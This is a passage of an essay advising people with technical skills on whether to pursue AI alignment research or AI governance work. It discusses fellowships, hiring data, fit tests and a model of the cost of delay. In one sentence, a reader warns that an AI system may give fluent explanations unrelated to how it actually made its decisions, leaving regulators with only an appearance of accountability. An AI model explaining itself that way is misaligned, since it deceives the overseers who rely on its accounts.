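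It is hard to know how much difference the fellowships make. Even if most fellows stayed in policy, that wouldn't show much, because people who apply already want policy careers. Comparing fellows with applicants who narrowly missed a place would give better evidence. The funding also raises a question about independence. Politico reported in 2023 that Open Philanthropy was funding Horizon fellows who worked on AI policy in Congress and federal agencies, and critics feared that this would draw lawmakers' attention away from the harms AI was already causing. Applicants should know who pays for a programme, particularly if they will be advising on laws that the funder cares about.

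Researchers can also contribute without leaving their jobs, by serving on advisory panels, helping to write technical standards or answering government requests for comment. The chip rule shows that comments can have an effect. When the bureau revised the rule in 2023, Kendler asked for more comments, including ideas for technical limits on how many chips a buyer could connect.

### Objections

Some people think technologists already have too much influence on AI policy. In *The Crisis of Technical Deference in AI Policy*, Mittelsteadt (2023), a researcher at the free-market Mercatus Center, counted 22 technologists, computer scientists and Silicon Valley executives among the 26 members of the White House's AI advisory committee. His main example is a task force on giving researchers outside the big companies access to computing power and data. Congress had required its 12 leaders to be technical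 experts. The task force's 104-page report had detailed plans for running the service but only two paragraphs on the problem it was supposed to solve. Whether researchers lack computing power is largely an economic question, and Mittelsteadt thought in most cases they did not.

Mittelsteadt was probably wrong about the most advanced models, which cost far more to train than a university can afford. But the task force should have examined the problem before designing a solution. Mittelsteadt is a computer scientist and agrees that most of the government has too little technical capacity. He objects to putting technologists in charge of questions outside their field, which is compatible with hiring more of them as advisers. The A800 illustrates why policy needs both kinds of expertise. An engineer could calculate how little the slower links would matter to a buyer, but an economist might have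 been quicker to see that Nvidia would redesign a chip before it gave up its Chinese customers.

A more practical objection is that some of these jobs involve little technical work. 80,000 Hours warns that people may spend more time writing and talking about technology than building it, usually for less money than industry would pay. Some people prefer this kind of work. Others may not expect it, and after two years of writing memos they may struggle to return to research because machine learning changes fast. Applicants can ask what the last person in the job produced, and how much of it was code or experiments.

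The hardest objection to answer is that governance tools serve whoever controls them. A software engineer who had moved into policy commented under *AI Governance Needs Technical Work* that the post left out who would use the tools it proposed. One of these is a switch that disables AI chips unless someone keeps authorising them. It could stop a reckless developer, but a government could also use it against a company that had displeased it. Engineers can reduce some of the danger by making devices that protect privacy and reveal tampering, as the post recommends, but deciding who should hold the authority is a matter for law. The commenter advised asking who will use a tool before building it, and telling powerful clients frankly what the consequences might be.

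Technical tools can also make oversight look stronger than it is. *Building Technology to Drive AI Governance* argues that technical people can do the most good by building ways to measure AI systems and make safety cheaper. One reader replied that a system may give fluent explanations that have nothing to do with how it made its decisions, leaving regulators with only the appearance of accountability.

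Engineers can make the opposite mistake and demand too much certainty. Another commenter on the 2022 post cites an account of the talks on the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, in which engineers kept trying to perfect the monitoring system beyond what the governments needed. This delayed the negotiations and helped the treaty's opponents argue that the monitoring wasn't good enough.

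## How can a person find out which work suits them?

Personal fit means how well someone would do in a job compared with others who might do it, given their abilities and what they enjoy. In *AGI safety career advice*, Ngo (2023) argues that the gap between a great and a mediocre fit "swamps" other differences in impact between most pairs of jobs in AI safety, though he gives no figures for this judgement. He advises people to find their fit through work with fast feedback, usually by doing a concrete project and seeing how quickly they make progress.

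Levin, by contrast, advised people to start with the most important kind of work and leave it only if they find good evidence that it doesn't suit them. The better advice depends on how much the two fields differ in value and how much a person already knows about their own abilities.

### Weighing fit against importance

A person can roughly compare two paths by multiplying, for each one, the value of an average person's work, their own output relative to that average, and their chance of getting a job. In an invented example, a software engineer would achieve five times as much as the average technical researcher but would be only average in governance.

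| Path | Value of average work | Her output | Chance of a job | Product |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Technical research | 1 | 5 | 20% | 1.0 |
| Governance, if worth twice as much | 2 | 1 | 30% | 0.6 |
| Governance, if worth ten times as much | 10 | 1 | 30% | 3.0 |

If average governance work is worth twice as much, she should still do technical research, as Ngo would expect, but if it is worth ten times as much, she should go into governance despite her talent. The answer changes when governance work is worth a little over three times as much. A gap that large is hard to defend for these two fields, since 80,000 Hours never claimed a big one and Levin reversed his ranking within about a year. Someone who knows they are much better at one kind of work should therefore usually do that work.

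Few people know at the start which work suits them, and Levin's advice was mainly for those who don't. Suppose the engineer has never tried research. She thinks there is a one in five chance that she would be five times as productive as the average researcher, and that otherwise she would be half as productive. Her expected output is 1.4 times the average, which gives technical research a product of only 0.28. If governance is worth 0.6, about twice as much, she would choose it on paper and never find out whether she excels at research. If she tests herself first, she has a one in five chance of finding that research is worth 1.0, and she can otherwise choose governance at 0.6. That averages 0.68, so the test is worthwhile as long as it reduces what she could achieve in her career by less than about 12%.

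The multiplication leaves out two things. Someone who doesn't get the job will do something else useful, so failure is not worth zero. And if she does get it, the employer would otherwise have hired someone else, so only what she adds beyond the runner-up should count. When hundreds of strong people apply, that difference may be much smaller than it seems.

### What each kind of work asks of people

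| | Technical alignment research | AI policy work |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Main skills | Programming, running experiments, judging results | Explaining technical matters plainly, building trust |
| Common frustrations | Most projects fail | Slow progress, compromise, partial wins |
| Feedback | Experiments often give a result within days | It may never be clear whether a policy helped |
| Setting | Small teams with similar interests | Formal offices where status and contacts matter |

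80,000 Hours lists demanding tests of fit for technical work, several from employers. Google DeepMind's safety team said it would probably interview a would-be research engineer who could reproduce a typical machine-learning paper in a few hundred hours. A hiring manager at Anthropic wanted to interview anyone who could fix a very serious bug in a major machine-learning library in a few weeks. A good sign for theoretical research is that a person could have got into a top-ten doctoral programme in mathematics or theoretical computer science. For would-be research leads, the test is getting into a top-20 doctoral programme in machine learning, which probably takes a first-author workshop paper and a third-author paper at a major conference.

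The two engineering tests date from before AI agents wrote most of the code, and no employer seems to have repeated them recently. An agent can now do much of a replication, so the hours it takes are probably a poor measure of a person's ability. In late 2025, MATS, a research training programme, interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders about the people they needed. The interviewees said that experienced engineers notice when AI-written code is badly designed, while junior engineers often accept it and build something that someone else has to rewrite. They also wanted "research taste", the ability to pick promising questions and keep a project to a sensible size. Reproducing a paper is still worth doing, but the better test now is whether someone can tell when the agent's version is wrong and decide what to try next.

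Data on MATS applicants also cast doubt on coding tests. MATS's *Does the CodeSignal paradox replicate across cohorts?*, an unsigned analysis, covers three intakes. If you picked one successful and one unsuccessful applicant at random, the successful one had the higher coding score 70 to 78% of the time. But among those who got in, the scores had almost no relationship with how mentors later rated them, with correlations between −0.18 and 0.02. This shows that a good score on a timed test is weak evidence of fit for research, but not that coding is useless. Each intake had only 57 to 71 fellows with ratings, and those who got in with low scores presumably had other strengths. In 2026, MATS also offered a work test of research taste. According to MATS's *Does the research-taste work test predict rankings?*, its grades included "Cheated", for applicants who misused AI tools. So some selectors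 still want to see what people can do without relying on an agent.

The criteria for policy work are based almost entirely on experience. 80,000 Hours warns that success in Washington depends on networking, status and influence as well as having the right ideas. Officials have little time to master every subject, so they depend on advisers they like and trust. The people MATS interviewed made similar points about building relationships with opponents and persisting through frustrating processes, but few of them worked in governance.

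80,000 Hours' *Policy and political skills* suggests asking whether you can name an institution where you would be reasonably happy and productive for a long time while playing by its rules. People who have worked there for years can describe the daily routine and how long promotion takes. 80,000 Hours knows some people who took promising policy jobs and then found the culture a terrible fit. But the article warns against ruling out government on a vague feeling, because some roles involve mostly research and much less networking.

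Policy work isn't always slow, either. Frances Kelsey had been at the American drug regulator for a month when she received thalidomide as her first assignment. She insisted on more rigorous tests despite pressure from the manufacturer. Only 17 children in the United States were born with defects from the drug, compared with more than 10,000 worldwide. Her case is famous because it is unusual. 80,000 Hours says many civil servants it speaks to don't feel they have much influence.

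### Who gets hired

Technical organisations have plenty of junior applicants but too few senior researchers to supervise them, so the organisations MATS interviewed mostly hire people who need little help. An applicant's best recommendation is having worked with someone the organisation trusts. The organisations expect demand for junior technical staff who mainly carry out other people's plans to fall within two to five years. In governance, the main shortage was of people with direct experience of government. Many technically strong candidates didn't know which agencies exist or how Congress differs from the executive branch.

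*Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (2026), a review of about three years of writing on hiring, largely agrees. It adds research managers and information-security specialists to the technical shortages, and notes that a good research manager needn't be a great researcher. In governance, it finds shortages of experienced political operators and of people who combine technical and policy knowledge. The governance evidence is thin because it comes partly from unpublished data, and almost no public information exists on what governance employers need. The review's account of technical hiring relies heavily on MATS, so it is not much of an independent check.

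Many people now enter through fellowships, and competition for places is severe. A MATS team member gives the programme's acceptance rates for 2022 and 2025 in a comment titled *the bar at MATS has raised every program for 4 years now*. MATS's *How many applicants made it to each stage?*, another part of the unsigned analysis, has the figures for summer 2026. Pivotal, whose fellowship covers both technical and governance work, gives its own typical acceptance rate and says similar programmes accept 1 to 5% of applicants.

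| Programme | Acceptance rate |
| --- | --- |
| MATS, summer 2022 | 33% |
| MATS, summer 2025 | 4.3% |
| MATS, summer 2026 | 5.7% (126 of 2,203) |
| – chose empirical research | 6.4% (107 of 1,683) |
| – chose theory | 5.2% (36 of 687) |
| – chose technical governance | 5.4% (20 of 373) |
| – chose policy and strategy | 3.8% (17 of 445) |
| Pivotal | About 3% |

The offer rates for the four kinds of work don't show which is hardest to enter, because applicants could choose several kinds and an offer counts under each one they chose. Low rates also make entry look harder than it is, because the same people apply to many programmes.

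Getting a fellowship doesn't guarantee a job. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* projects that 2,000 to 2,500 people will finish research fellowships in 2026, about twice as many as McAleese counted in the whole field in 2025. MATS reports that 80% of its fellows from before 2025 went on to work on AI safety, but it is one of the most prestigious programmes, and some of them would have done so anyway. Governance has roughly 15 to 20 fellowships, which train perhaps several hundred people a year. A few of these fellowships left places empty despite plenty of applicants. That fits the claim that qualified people are scarce, although many technical fellowships also leave places empty.

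A rejection is weak evidence about fit. MATS's *What application features predict mentor-eval scores?* compares the information in successful applications with mentors' later ratings. That information explained 8%, 34% and 26% of the variation in ratings in the three intakes, and some of this must be chance because each intake had fewer than 70 people. The ratings are also crude. MATS (2026), the summary of the same analysis, reports that mentors' scores for different skills mostly reflected a single overall impression. Failing at the first stage in 2026 was more informative, because about 90% of applicants passed it.

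Since employers rely so much on people they know, it can help to approach them directly. By 2023, a friend of Ngo's had held jobs at four leading alignment organisations, and none of the jobs existed until she suggested that the organisation hire someone with her skills. Far fewer people were asking for work this way then, but doing a small piece of work for a researcher or policy organisation still gives both sides better evidence than an application form.

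### Cheap tests

An appendix to Levin's post suggests starting technical work with six hours on the problem of eliciting latent knowledge. If those are among the worst six hours of a person's week, alignment research may not be a good choice. This exercise mainly tests interest in theory. For experimental work, Ngo recommends starting with an introductory guide to interpretability, the study of what happens inside neural networks, then replicating papers and trying to improve on their results. He thinks first-year undergraduate mathematics is enough to start, though people need to be able to code. 80,000 Hours says the best test for many people is an ordinary job as a machine-learning engineer, which takes longer but pays a salary.

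Someone curious about policy could spend a weekend reading the main provisions of an AI law, write two pages on what to change, and ask a policy professional to criticise them. BlueDot Impact, a nonprofit that runs courses on AI safety, has a selective governance course that takes six days full-time. Informal chats with people in the field are another way to test fit without much commitment. 80,000 Hours says that 20 to 30 are not unusual for someone trying to enter a new area of Washington policy, and a person who dreads them after the first few has learned something about their fit that reading might not have shown. 80,000 Hours recommends the networking guide from Emerging Tech Policy Careers, which also has guides to security clearances and to jobs for people who aren't American citizens.

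For governance research, Ngo advises choosing one topic and writing about it. He lists about two dozen, including how to detect data centres and where the biggest gaps in American export controls are. In 2023 he thought a newcomer could plausibly advance knowledge of one within six months. That is probably harder now that more people work on these questions, but 80,000 Hours still says that a single widely read analysis can make someone a credible voice. An internship is a much better test than writing of whether a person would like working in government. The people MATS interviewed also valued experience inside policy processes far more than projects done in isolation.

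Applying for a fellowship is a more time-consuming test. In *2026 Winter AI Safety Fellowship Application Experiences Results*, yeedrag (2025) reports spending 22 hours on a MATS application and not getting a place. Thirteen of those hours went on separate applications to individual mentors. Much of the general form could be reused for other programmes, so applying to several takes less time than it first appears.

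Ngo's advice to seek fast feedback works better for technical research than for policy. An engineer soon learns whether the code runs and the result holds up. A policy intern quickly learns whether colleagues find a memo useful, but not whether the policy it supports will reduce any danger. An anonymous governance grantmaker quoted in *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* thinks that even people who work directly in political advocacy learn little about which of their actions helped. The grantmaker was defending funders who have no advocacy experience, and so had a reason to play down the value of that experience, but 80,000 Hours describes similar uncertainty. A person who sees progress sooner in technical work is therefore not necessarily better at it.

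People can also easily give up on a kind of work too early. 80,000 Hours points out that people can come to enjoy work as they get better at it. Ngo suggests that someone who is good at a kind of work but doesn't enjoy it should quit only if even a string of successes fails to excite them. He says that people who fit a job well often get frustrated that everyone else keeps missing something obvious. But overconfident people feel this frustration too, and a few top researchers told him they had never felt it, so it is a poor test of fit without outside criticism.

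### Which to try first, and what delay costs

Technical work is usually the easier place to start for someone with machine-learning skills and no strong preference. 80,000 Hours notes that technical researchers may be able to move into governance later, and moving the other way is harder. But another six months of studying machine learning alone would teach someone with a computer science degree little that a congressional office needs. They could spend those months learning how the office works.

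Party ties can rule people out of some jobs, and a political donation can't be undone. People who are still undecided should therefore try a think tank, a course or nonpartisan research before they work on a campaign or donate to one. They can still take a partisan job later.

Testing also postpones the rest of a career. A commenter under Levin's post modelled the effect by assuming that each year there is a 5% chance that transformative AI arrives and makes further work pointless, and that a person's productivity grows by 30% a year until it reaches 100 times its starting level. On these assumptions, a year's delay reduces expected lifetime impact by 6.6%. Most of the loss comes from pushing every later year of work back by one, which makes each 5% less likely to come before transformative AI. The rest comes from losing a final, highly productive year before retirement.

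Applying the same assumptions to a forty-year career shows what a higher yearly chance changes.

| Yearly chance of transformative AI | Even odds within | Cost of a year's delay | Share of expected impact in the first ten years |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5% | 14 years | 7% | 4% |
| 10% | 7 years | 11% | 10% |
| 20% | 3 years | 20% | 35% |

At 5%, a year of exploration is worthwhile if it makes the rest of the career about 7% better. At 20%, it has to make it 25% better. The engineer in the earlier example, who could give up 12% of her career's impact to test herself, would have well over a year at 5% and about seven months at 20%. Either is plenty of time to replicate a paper and do a policy internship.

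The model probably overstates what a person loses by testing, because a replication or an internship also builds skills. It may also be wrong about when work stops mattering, since governments might need good advisers most just after very powerful AI arrives. The last column matters more for choosing a job. At 5%, nearly all of a person's expected impact comes after the first decade, so a doctorate or a slow climb through government can be worthwhile. At 20%, over a third of it comes in the first ten years, which favours whichever work the person can already do well.
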